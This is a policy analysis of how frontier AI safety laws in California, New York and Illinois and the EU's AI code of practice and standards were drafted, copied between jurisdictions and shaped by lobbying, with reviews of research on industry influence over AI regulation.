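| Main supervisor | Attorney general and emergency services division | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

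The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the June text and enacts a new article. Its definitions of a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident follow California's almost word for word, including the exemption for deception in a test "designed to elicit this behavior". The threshold for the number of victims is better evidence of copying because it is arbitrary. New York had already settled on 100 but switched to California's 50, which Senator Wiener's office had chosen more or less arbitrarily. The lower threshold makes the law slightly stricter, so companies had no reason to want it except to match California.

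New York's drafters also left a small mistake. California's statute puts the duty to send the state summaries of risks from internal use in the section on transparency. New York moved that duty to the section on reporting, but its clause exempting the summaries from public records requests still refers to the transparency section, which would be correct in California's statute.

New York's final law dropped an important ban. The June text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), prohibited large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI safety rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, uses Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of the resulting gap. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to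 Mythos because it was so good at finding security flaws in software, but no authority could have made the company do so. The June ban might have allowed New York to act in such a case, although the state would have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable.

The incident-reporting rules also became weaker. The text New York's legislators passed in June required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights within 72 hours if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The final law copies SB 53's rule, which covers only thefts that lead to death or injury.

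CSIS thinks New York dropped another provision, on distilled models, because legislators realised that developers might find other ways to make small models powerful. I doubt this, since the amendment replaced the whole definition of a frontier model at once. The provision had covered models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million, and CSIS connects it with concern about DeepSeek, whose R1 model reportedly cost about $6 million. But the provision applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on frontier models in total, so a company making $6 million models would have had to make 17 of them before the law covered it.

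New York kept or added some stricter rules. A company's safety framework must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, whereas California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement every two years and, if it is privately held, name everyone who owns at least 5% of it. Large developers pay for the new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can also write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). This looks like financial regulation, in which companies register, disclose their owners and pay for their own supervision. These differences fit the prediction that legislatures copy definitions with fewer changes than enforcement provisions.

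Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a clash between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. The result looks like a compromise, with lighter duties in exchange for a specialised regulator. But the governor's negotiations can't explain why RAISE doesn't require audits or protect whistleblowers, because legislators had already removed both provisions from the March 2025 New York State Senate bill before they passed it in June.

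### Illinois combines several texts

Illinois moved much faster. SB 315 dates from January 2025, and its title, "BUSINESS-TECH", suggests that it began as a placeholder. The bill stalled in April 2025, and senators revived it in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first of four amendments on May 11, and the Senate adopted all four and passed the bill 52 to 5 on May 21. The House passed it 110 to 0 six days later, without amendments. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6.

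Legislators could work this quickly partly because others had written much of the law for them. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes it as modelled on the California and New York laws. The details in Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* make it possible to be more precise:

- The framework clause uses California's weaker wording, "describes how the large frontier developer approaches", and the definition of a covered employee also follows California's.
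- The disclosure statements and the 72-hour deadline come from New York. The deadline starts when a developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, a phrase New York had used since its first draft.
- The audit clause comes largely from New York's abandoned draft of March 2025. Both texts require a developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance", and both tell the auditor to assess the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel".

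New York's audit clause in turn closely followed the one in SB 1047. Illinois therefore enacted wording in 2026 that Newsom had vetoed in 2024 and New York's legislators had rejected in 2025.

Illinois also lists the contents of an incident report twice. One list matches the list in California's law and New York's final law, and the other matches New York's 2025 drafts. Both include the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. This repetition suggests that the drafters copied from two texts rather than writing the section from scratch.

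Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315* (2026) lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same as New York's. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), disclosure to the state and whistleblower protection begin in 2027, and the duties to write a framework and have it audited begin on January 1, 2028.

The auditor checks whether the company has followed the Act's rules on frameworks, disclosure and honest statements. If a company promises in its framework to run a biological weapons test before each release, the auditor can check whether it did. But the Act doesn't require the auditor to test the model or judge the quality of the company's own test. It also leaves out a requirement, found in SB 53's rejected audit clause, that auditors report unclear parts of a framework, so a company that writes a vague one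 may pass its audit fairly easily.

### Why audits passed in Illinois

Technical progress probably doesn't explain why Illinois adopted an audit requirement after California rejected one. Illinois's audits start two years earlier than California's clause would have required. Illinois requires auditors to have experience working with experts on frontier model safety, but that requirement doesn't itself create such experts.

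Political timing may have helped. CSIS reports that the release of Mythos in April 2026 made even the Trump administration consider government checks on new models before release, and Illinois revived its bill a few weeks later. But the audit idea predates Mythos's release. Representative Daniel Didech, who became SB 315's chief sponsor in the House, had already included audits in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*.

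Earlier laws had also made audits easier to accept. California already required large developers to publish frameworks and comply with them. An auditor in Illinois would mostly check work that companies already had to do, whereas SB 1047 would have introduced the duties and the audits together.

SB 315 had an unusually broad coalition of sponsors, including the Democratic speaker of the House and the Republican leaders of both chambers. Most of the House sponsors joined on the day of the vote, when the text was already final, so the sponsor list shows that the bill was popular, but not who had insisted on audits. Pritzker signed the bill as the legislature passed it, without a veto like Newsom's or a rewrite like Hochul's.

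A change in industry positions is the hardest explanation to test, but the Illinois Act contains several terms that companies would have liked. It lets them restrict an auditor's note-taking and make auditors read sensitive documents on company premises. New York's 2025 draft would have let the attorney general see the full audit report, while Illinois gives the state a redacted one. The Illinois Act still exempts any unredacted report the state holds from freedom of information requests, which may be left over from an earlier draft that gave the state full access.

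The section on federal law may have mattered more. California and New York let developers substitute an equivalent federal rule only for their incident reports. Illinois lets them substitute federal rules for compliance with the whole Act, provided that those rules also require independent audits. A company that expects Congress to act might accept a state audit on those terms, since it could later satisfy Illinois by following one national law. (Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly would have let developers meet some duties by following the EU's code or signing an agreement with a federal agency, much as OpenAI had proposed in California.)

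These terms suggest that companies bargained over how audits would work but failed to remove the audits, or didn't try very hard to. The audits most plausibly survived because ready-made text was available, companies already had duties in California, and the governor didn't object. The text doesn't show which of these was decisive.

### California prepares for audits without requiring them

In September 2026, Newsom signed two California bills on AI auditing. SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. AB 1405 creates a state registry for AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reported.

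Neither the agency nor SB 813 can make a company hire one of these organisations, as the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly states. But the bill gives companies one possible reason to hire one, because in a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit that meets the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. SB 1047 had treated compliance with safety practices similarly.

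In January, the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) named the organisation Fathom as the bill's source and described a new state commission on AI standards and safety. The final text dropped the commission and gave its work to an existing agency. The Senate approved the bill 37 to 0.

SB 813 makes the technical explanation for California's 2025 decision somewhat more plausible. If legislators dropped audits from SB 53 because nobody knew how to conduct them, a programme to develop methods would be a sensible next step. But California could have paired the programme with an audit duty that began later, as the 2025 clause would have. Instead, it chose to increase the supply of auditors without requiring anyone to hire them, leaving the demand to companies or other states. Illinois requires audits but leaves the supply of auditors to others, so its developers may end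 up hiring organisations that California has designated.

### Borrowing for legal safety, or for companies' convenience?

CSIS compared nine frameworks: six state bills (including SB 1047), the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the commitments companies made in Seoul, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine called for developers to write a safety plan, publish it, assess the risks of their models and reduce those risks. CSIS also found that modest bills reflecting what companies already did had become law, while the most demanding ones had failed. The legislative findings in New York's final RAISE Act also describe frontier AI frameworks as an existing industry practice.

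The pattern is real, but the nine frameworks are not independent cases, because their drafters read each other's work and often consulted the same people. Measures can also seem modest only in hindsight. In 2025, a mandatory audit looked likely to fail, but Illinois enacted one a year later.

CSIS suggests that the final version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect" on later bills, which seems right, though it offered drafters more political than legal security. SB 53 was less than three months old when Hochul signed RAISE and had not yet taken effect, so no court had interpreted it and no company had been fined under it. That makes legal safety, the motive Watson's theory of legal transplants would suggest, a less likely explanation for the similar texts. California had, however, shown that a governor of a state with a large AI industry would sign such a law.

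The other explanation, that companies lobbied for a single set of duties, fits New York better. The legislature had already passed a complete bill, so it had no need to borrow a text, and the replacement came during negotiations with the governor, under pressure from industry. An aim of matching California would also explain the switch from 100 victims to 50. Companies gain most from uniform definitions, since they can use one system to decide which models and incidents count. Different deadlines matter less, because a company can report to every state within 72 hours.

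Neither explanation accounts well for Illinois's audit clause. Its wording came from failed bills, so it offered little legal safety, and companies seeking uniform duties are unlikely to have asked for an audit that no other state required. The clause more likely came from people who wanted audits and knew the earlier bills. CSIS reports that state lawmakers coordinated and that many of the same advocacy groups worked on several bills. Lawmakers and groups connected in this way can spread strict clauses between states as easily as light ones.

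Lawyers disagree about how uniform the three state laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine sees them as a de facto national standard, while Levi and colleagues call them part of an emerging patchwork. The laws are closer to a national standard on definitions and safety frameworks, but companies still have to deal with each state separately on supervision, fees and audits.

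## Europe's code of practice, technical standards and delays, 2024–2026

California, New York and Illinois wrote most of their safety rules into their statutes. The EU's AI Act left far more for others to write after legislators signed it in June 2024. Independent experts would draft a code of practice for companies with general-purpose models, and standards bodies would draft harmonised standards for high-risk systems such as recruitment software. The code arrived about two months late, but the duties it explained still began on schedule in August 2025. The standards were much later, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties that depended on them.

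### Thirteen chairs and a thousand participants

The Commission's AI Office had to have the code ready by early May 2025. It appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, who wrote the text. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former Member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, and Rishi Bommasani, later the first-named author of California's expert report. The chairs and vice-chairs led four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered assessing systemic risk, reducing it by technical means, and managing it within a company.

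About 1,000 people and organisations took part in drawing up the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The European Commission explained that participants could comment at meetings or in writing within two weeks. The chairs received 427 submissions before drafting began, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second, according to the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version in July 2025.

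Companies that develop models also had separate workshops with the chairs. The first took place on October 23, 2024, three weeks before the first draft, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025). Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, and the German group LobbyControl tried to measure the companies' advantage in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025). They drew on interviews with participants, confidential lobbying papers and a reported list of the organisations invited to the workshops. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of that list.

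The roughly 350 other organisations had much less access. They submitted questions in advance through an app, where other participants could upvote them, and they couldn't unmute themselves in meetings. Civil society groups didn't get their own workshop until after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* adds that leading US companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text.

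Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. That was true of the process as a whole, but a company that could talk to the chairs for an hour didn't need many allies in the large video calls.

The count of US companies is weaker evidence because it shows only who was invited, not who changed the text. The code's heaviest duties would fall mostly on American companies, since they develop most of the leading models. These companies also know things that drafters need, such as how long a dangerous-capability test takes and what access an outside tester requires, and a code written without them might well have been unworkable. But their expertise is a much better reason to ask them how a test works than to let them decide which risks they must test for. We can learn more by following particular provisions through the drafts.

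### The list of systemic risks

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six risks that companies signing the code would have to treat as systemic: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; automated AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination.

Five weeks later the chairs reduced the list to five by making automated research part of "loss of human oversight". They explained in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that a model's capabilities are not risks in themselves. This makes sense, because the ability to do AI research is dangerous only if it leads to something else, such as a model that improves faster than people can test it. The change seems meant to make the categories clearer, and there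 is no sign that companies asked for it.

The second draft also had a separate list of "additional risks for consideration", including privacy violations, major accidents and sexual images of children. Critics objected that this created a hierarchy in which harms to fundamental rights were optional. But the first draft had said only that companies "may" identify such risks, so the new promise to consider them was slightly stronger.

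The more important change came in March 2025, when the chairs moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the required list to the optional one. Google and Microsoft had asked for this in identical wording, in papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. The digital rights group CDT (2024) had instead asked the chairs to broaden the category by deleting the words "large-scale" and "illegal", partly because a focus on scale might neglect discrimination against small minorities.

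There are also two possible explanations that don't involve lobbying, one of which is legal. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A simple program that ranks job applicants can discriminate, so discrimination arguably isn't specific to advanced models. The second draft had made this objection easier by attributing discrimination to a model's "propensities", meaning its tendencies rather than its capabilities. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) criticises this narrow reading, pointing out that the Act's preamble recognises harmful bias and discrimination as risks, and that a model used in thousands of products can spread bias much further than a single program.

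The narrow reading is reasonable, but the chairs kept discrimination on the list in December under the same definition. They also didn't apply the narrow reading very consistently, since manipulation remained a required risk even though less advanced models can write propaganda too.

The other explanation is technical. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, noted that researchers have no generally accepted definition of fairness, which makes bias hard to test for. Anka Reuel was a vice-chair, so the drafters knew about the problem. But the same paper reported that no evaluations existed for many kinds of risk. Tests for loss of control were hardly more mature than tests for bias, yet that risk stayed on the list. One of the chairs' criteria in December was that methods for assessing a risk existed or could reasonably be developed, and they evidently thought discrimination met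 it.

Lobbying therefore best explains the timing, and the legal argument provided a justification. Trade associations similarly got results on SB 53 in California by quoting the experts' own advice. But Google and Microsoft had sent their papers to member states, and no published document shows who passed the request to the chairs or whether the chairs had already changed their minds.

The final code names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also requires companies to search for other systemic risks and to consider a list that includes risks to non-discrimination. This partly addressed 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025), which argued that the Act requires companies to assess every systemic risk, even if the businesses using their models have their own duties. But each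 company still decides whether a risk outside the four is serious enough to count.

### Testing by outsiders

In November 2024, the chairs wanted companies to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before releasing a model. They left open who would be qualified to do the testing, and asked how the code could allow for a testing industry that was still immature.

The December draft was much more specific and also narrower. A company would need an outside assessment of a risk in only two situations:

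- It couldn't show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market.
- It lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself, for example because the test required classified information about weapons.

If a company's new model did no better on biology tests than a rival's model that Europeans already use, the company could rely on its own tests. If the new model could also plan laboratory experiments that no earlier model could, the company would need an outside assessor. If it searched in good faith and found nobody qualified, it could still go ahead if it explained this in its report to the AI Office.

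The second draft describes the lobbying behind the change, which is unusual for this kind of document. Some participants had asked for stricter rules, while others wanted outside assessment to be voluntary. Model providers said that external assessment was too new, that the tests could be unnecessary and burdensome, and that the measure might in effect require approval before each release. The chairs wrote that they had narrowed the measure to address these concerns and that the result matched their reading of the Act's preamble.

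So companies influenced this change, but they were right about the shortage of qualified testers. The chairs had raised it a month earlier. They may have heard about it at the October workshop, but Reuel and colleagues had described the gaps in evaluation before the drafting began. The fear of an approval system was a political objection, and the chairs met it by letting companies disagree with the assessors' conclusions and submit the results only at release.

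The exceptions also fit the technical explanation. The chairs still required outside testing for models with new dangers, but excused companies that could not find a qualified assessor. If they had only wanted to satisfy the companies, they could have made all outside testing voluntary. By the test used for the hypothetical audit clause at the start, an exception that fits the stated problem suggests that the problem was real.

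The final code words the duty more strongly and makes outside evaluation the rule, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. In practice this is close to the December version. The code still goes further than the American state laws, none of which requires outsiders to test a model.

Outside testing may have survived because companies cared more about copyright. A participant from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The third draft replaced a ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright with a promise to make reasonable efforts to reduce infringing output.

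The two provisions also affected each other. 5Rights Foundation objected that, under the third draft, outsiders would assess only the risks a company had identified. Once discrimination was no longer on the required list, a company could avoid an outside test for it by deciding that the risk wasn't systemic.

The December draft had also asked companies to create a safe harbour for researchers testing released models, a protection that California's experts wanted and SB 53 left out. Few participants had objected to the November version of this measure. The December draft attached measurable indicators to it, including access for outside evaluators within 30 days of a formal request. In March the chairs dropped all such indicators from the code, which made it shorter but also made a breach harder to prove. They said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead.

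### Pressure on the final text

The companies' strongest bargaining tool was their freedom to refuse to sign. If the main developers had refused, the AI Office would have had to assess each company's own way of complying with the Act. Meta's chief lobbyist said early in 2025 that the company would not sign the code as it stood, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. Euronews (2025) reported that the US Mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code.

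The chairs missed the May deadline, and the AI Office published their final text on July 10. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* (2025), industry groups mostly called the code too restrictive, while civil society and safety advocates thought the drafters had deferred too much to technology companies. Either side could have complained about almost any text, so these complaints don't show that the balance was right. Google eventually signed the code, but Meta did not.

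Campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. The lead firm, Wavestone, had received an award as a Microsoft partner in 2024, and in June 2025 two campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman (Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). The consultants prepared meetings and summarised written comments, which could have affected what the chairs noticed. The complaint is reasonable as an objection to procedure, but it is poor evidence that the consultants affected the text, since Corporate Europe Observatory doesn't identify any clause that changed because of them.

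### How Europe writes a standard

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems leave out details that companies need. For example, training data must be "sufficiently representative", but the Act doesn't specify how many older applicants a recruitment software company must include in its data, or how much worse the software may perform for them than for others. A harmonised standard might set a number, prescribe a way to measure the gap, or only require the company to choose its own limit and record its reasons.

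European standards go through several stages:

1. The Commission sends a formal request that lists the topics and a deadline. It asked CEN and CENELEC for the AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025.
2. A joint committee of the two organisations divides the work among groups of experts. National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, nominate delegates. Companies usually take part through these national bodies and pay for their employees' time.
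3. The experts look for consensus, which means that no important group maintains its opposition on a substantial point. They don't have to be unanimous, but they must try to resolve serious objections.
4. The national bodies comment on the draft and vote, normally twice, and larger countries' votes count for more.
5. The Commission checks the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Only then does the presumption of compliance apply.

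This procedure works well for products that engineers already understand, but AI was harder. The committee had to write standards that would suit recruitment, border control and medical software alike. The Commission also requested the standards more than a year before legislators signed the Act, so the experts began work while the law was still changing. Consensus gives every delegation some power to delay, which is useful to a company that would prefer the duties to start later.

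None of the requested standards was ready by the April 2025 deadline. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC allowed the most delayed drafts to skip the second vote, which saved time but removed part of the procedure that is supposed to make standards legitimate.

The EU could have used more of the AI standards that international bodies had already published, and world trade rules require governments to use such standards unless they are unsuitable. But Kaminski and Selbst point out that this could bring American and Chinese values into a law meant to protect European ones. The Commission reportedly left out ETSI, Europe's third official standards body, because it feared foreign influence there. Some of the delay therefore came from a political choice to write European standards.

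### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

Under the original Act, duties for listed uses such as recruitment would have begun on August 2, 2026, and those for AI in products such as lifts a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Under its proposal, the duties would begin after it had confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than December 2, 2027 for listed uses and August 2, 2028 for products. Parliament and the Council made those two dates the fixed starting dates. The amendments took effect in late July 2026, days before the duties for listed uses would have begun.

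The technical case for delay is strong. Without standards, each company would have had to decide for itself what "sufficiently representative" meant, and then perhaps pay to redo the work once the standards came out. Small companies would have found this hardest. Companies with biometric systems would also have had to hire an outside assessor, since they had no standards to follow.

Like the high-risk duties, the general-purpose duties lacked harmonised standards, which are not expected until August 2027 or later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Businesses and the US government pressed the EU to delay both sets of duties, but the general-purpose duties began on time in August 2025, three weeks after the code appeared. Political pressure alone did not delay the duties that had a detailed text to explain them, so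 the lack of such a text probably contributed to the delay of the high-risk duties.

The comparison is imperfect because the general-purpose duties affect a few large, mostly foreign companies, while the high-risk duties affect many European ones, whose complaints carry more weight with European governments. The Commission also couldn't fine general-purpose model providers until August 2026, so the on-time start was less of a burden for them.

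Politics partly explains why the EU chose delay over other solutions. The Act let the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards were late or inadequate, and following these would have given companies the same presumption of compliance as following the standards. The Commission could have prepared them once the April 2025 deadline had passed. But writing rules for so many uses would have taken many staff and made the Commission directly responsible for unpopular details. Its priorities had also changed. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen promised to implement the Act in an "innovation-friendly" way, and that month the Commission announced it would withdraw its proposal on AI liability.

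Other parts of the package had little to do with late standards. For example, the Commission proposed to end companies' duty to register systems that were on the high-risk list but that they had judged not to be high-risk. Registering a system does not require a technical standard. Late standards therefore explain why there was a delay, but the wish to deregulate better explains the extra changes and the Commission's reluctance to write the missing rules.

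The episode also counts against MacDonagh's idea that regulators' experience drives amendments, because the EU changed the high-risk duties before any company had to follow them. Legislators had learned that the supporting documents weren't ready, but not whether the duties work.

### Hard law around soft standards

Kaminski and Selbst call the AI Act a "legal exoskeleton", hard on the outside and soft inside. The Act binds companies directly and carries large fines, but it leaves others to specify most of what companies must do, and the result may be quite permissive. For example, a regulator can fine a company heavily for ignoring a standard, but almost any company can comply with a standard that only requires it to choose a suitable limit for errors.

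The usual defence of this arrangement is that legislators are too slow to write technical specifications themselves, which was the reasoning behind the EU's 1985 reform of product law. European standards bodies are also less private than American ones. The Commission requests their work and can reject it, and the AI Act calls for balanced representation of the groups affected. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that harmonised standards form part of EU law and ruled that the public had a right to see the product safety standards at issue in the case.

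Kaminski and Selbst accept many of these points but find it "downright bizarre" to let private standards bodies decide questions of fundamental rights. They doubt that the Commission will be a reliable check, because it isn't a human rights body. The Court of Justice has twice struck down arrangements that the Commission approved for sending personal data to the United States. The safeguard on representation is also weak, because a charity with only one employee to follow the whole process can make limited use of a right to attend.

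They also worry that companies will look for the weakest route to compliance, and might keep following the code if the standard for general-purpose models turned out stricter. This danger is less certain than they suggest. Article 55 lets companies rely on a code "until a harmonised standard is published", which implies that the code's special status ends then. But the next part of the article mentions codes and standards as alternatives, so a company could argue that it continues.

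Much of the disagreement comes from treating a standard as a single decision. Statisticians are better than members of parliament at deciding how to measure the difference between a recruitment program's error rates for men and women, because that question is mostly technical. Deciding how large a difference the law should tolerate means choosing who bears the harm, which no test can settle and engineers have no special authority to decide. Legislators could leave the measurement method to a standards body and set the limit themselves, or assign the limit to a public authority that has to explain its decision and defend it in court.

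Separating technical questions from value judgements is harder in practice, because the choice of measure can itself involve a value judgement. A hiring program may make mistakes about men and women equally often, yet wrongly reject a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men. Choosing which of these figures counts partly decides what fairness means, which is a good reason to include people who represent job applicants when experts choose the measure. The chairs of the code set a useful example in December 2024, when they published what each side had asked for and why they had changed the text. Standards committees do most of their work in private, so outsiders may never know which choices were technical.

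## Studies of who influences AI rules, 2024–2026

US federal agencies do more of their work in public than European standards committees. An agency considering a new rule usually invites written comments and publishes them, so researchers can compare what companies and their critics told it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) uses these comments to study who gives regulators evidence about AI.

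### Evidence in public comments

Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and selected 40 requests for comment from ten agencies. Each request was closely related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. They collected 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing near-identical copies from mass campaigns, some unusable files, and comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals.

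The team then used a language model to find the passages where commenters cited a source, and tested the model's accuracy against 101 documents they had labelled by hand. They sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites.

Businesses sent more of these comments than any other group, but a business comment of typical length cited only about four sources. Comments of the same length from universities, advocacy groups and government bodies cited more than twice as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as individual companies did, which suggests that companies rely on informal sources while their associations make the legal case.

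The researchers tested for "information capture", in which companies gain control over a regulator's decisions through the volume and complexity of the technical material they supply. They found little evidence that public comments alone have this effect. Businesses were also not unusually likely to cite their own work. Just 38 organisations, including companies, advocacy groups and universities, made 55% of all self-citations.

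Citations are a poor measure of how much a commenter knows. A company that has tested its own model can describe the results without citing anyone. If it cites a technical report on its own website, the study may count the report as a website, along with news articles and social media posts. The low number of research citations therefore doesn't show that companies gave regulators little technical information.

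The study also did not measure any effect on final rules, because many of the requests had not led to a regulation. Research on other federal rules is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Webb Yackee and others that found businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies discuss comments partly to build a record they can defend in court, so a mention in the final rule is weak evidence of influence.

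### The channels companies use

Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied influence more broadly in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and policy experts at think tanks and advocacy groups in January and February 2024, before any US state had enacted a frontier safety law. They defined regulatory capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and harms the public interest, so persuading legislators to fix a bad clause counts as influence but not capture.

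| Channel | Interviews that named it, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Promoting voluntary safety commitments as the basis for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Funding laboratories or lending them computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Dismissing critics who have never built an AI system |
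| Influence on the media | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |

Only one interviewee mentioned procedural obstruction, suggesting that some companies might be deliberately delaying the work of standards bodies.

The numbers are counts of interviews in which a channel was treated as important, and they don't measure how well it works. The sample was small and not random, and it excluded anyone then employed by a company that develops general-purpose models. Those employees might have described the same meetings quite differently.

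Most interviewees did not think companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They worried mainly that rules would be too weak or would never pass, and only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that would shut out competitors. It adds that many other groups, including lawyers, media companies and universities whose incomes AI threatens, could pressure an AI regulator.

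A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want a law that requires what they already do, since complying costs them little and the law forces competitors to match them. Anthropic's support for SB 53 partly fits this account.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues identified 27 patterns of corporate capture. They then searched 100 news articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and found 249 cases that fitted the patterns. The most common involved narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation", and breaches or contentious readings of existing law.

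This method probably overestimates capture. Journalists have little reason to report a company's request that officials ignored, and a company can repeat a slogan about innovation without convincing anyone. The count is therefore better evidence of companies' attempts at influence than of their success. Tran and colleagues also cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule matching one group's wishes is not enough to establish capture.

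### Parties and committees in the states

In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, political scientists Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) studied votes on state AI bills. Their database covers bills from 2018 to 2022 and includes 32 final votes, in which legislators cast more than 1,700 individual votes. They distinguished consumer protection bills from other AI bills, which mostly promote economic development.

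States under Democratic control were more likely to adopt AI laws, while states with rising unemployment or inflation were less likely to. Democrats and liberals were also more likely to vote for consumer protection bills, but votes on the other bills showed no clear partisan pattern. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators in states with high unemployment feared looking inattentive to jobs, which is plausible but can't be established from votes.

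AI bills at first divided the parties relatively little, but by 2022 the average AI vote was more partisan than the average vote on all subjects. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2025) study how an issue that had seemed bipartisan became divisive. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States*, which uses bills from 43 states in 2023 and 2024, describes a familiar split between Republicans, who favour minimal regulation, and Democrats, who favour earlier intervention.

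These findings don't transfer easily to frontier safety. All 32 votes took place before ChatGPT was released, and the Illinois House later passed its frontier safety bill with no votes against. Party control may help predict whether a state regulates AI at all, but it is much less useful for predicting the form of the law. Democrats controlled both states when California rejected mandatory audits and Illinois adopted them.

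Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) studied the advice that states commission for themselves. In *Regulating AI*, they found that 31 states had set up AI committees, 18 of which had published reports. They compared the risks in those reports with a catalogue of risks drawn from research in human–computer interaction (the study of how people use computers) and related fields.

The committees focused more on benefits than on risks, which they often discussed briefly and vaguely. They also tended to list risks separately, while researchers in the field emphasise how a technology works in a particular social setting. For example, a system for managing wildfires may help officials who oversee a large area but do little for field workers who already know the terrain. A committee that considers only the system's technical abilities could overestimate its benefits.

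This suggests that much of the research doesn't reach legislators, though the study covers committee reports, not the laws that followed. A gap between the reports and the catalogue could also mean that officials and researchers have different priorities. Migineishvili and colleagues accept that neither group's view is ideal. They cite a finding by Parinandi's team that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. But the committees may not have caused this, since a state where AI is already a concern is likely both to form a committee and to pass such laws.

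### Tracing copied text

The most direct test of influence would compare what lobbyists asked for with what legislators enacted. No published study appears to have done this systematically for AI safety statutes, although the trade associations' letter on SB 53 can be compared with the enacted law by hand.

The closest work is on other AI bills. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026), a report by Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), compared 1,804 state and federal bills with two model bills. One came from Workday, which sells software for managing employees, and the other from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. The federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024 closely resembled the Lawyers' Committee text, as did a handful of bills each year. Far fewer bills resembled Workday's text in 2025 than in 2024, though the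 2025 data ended in mid-April.

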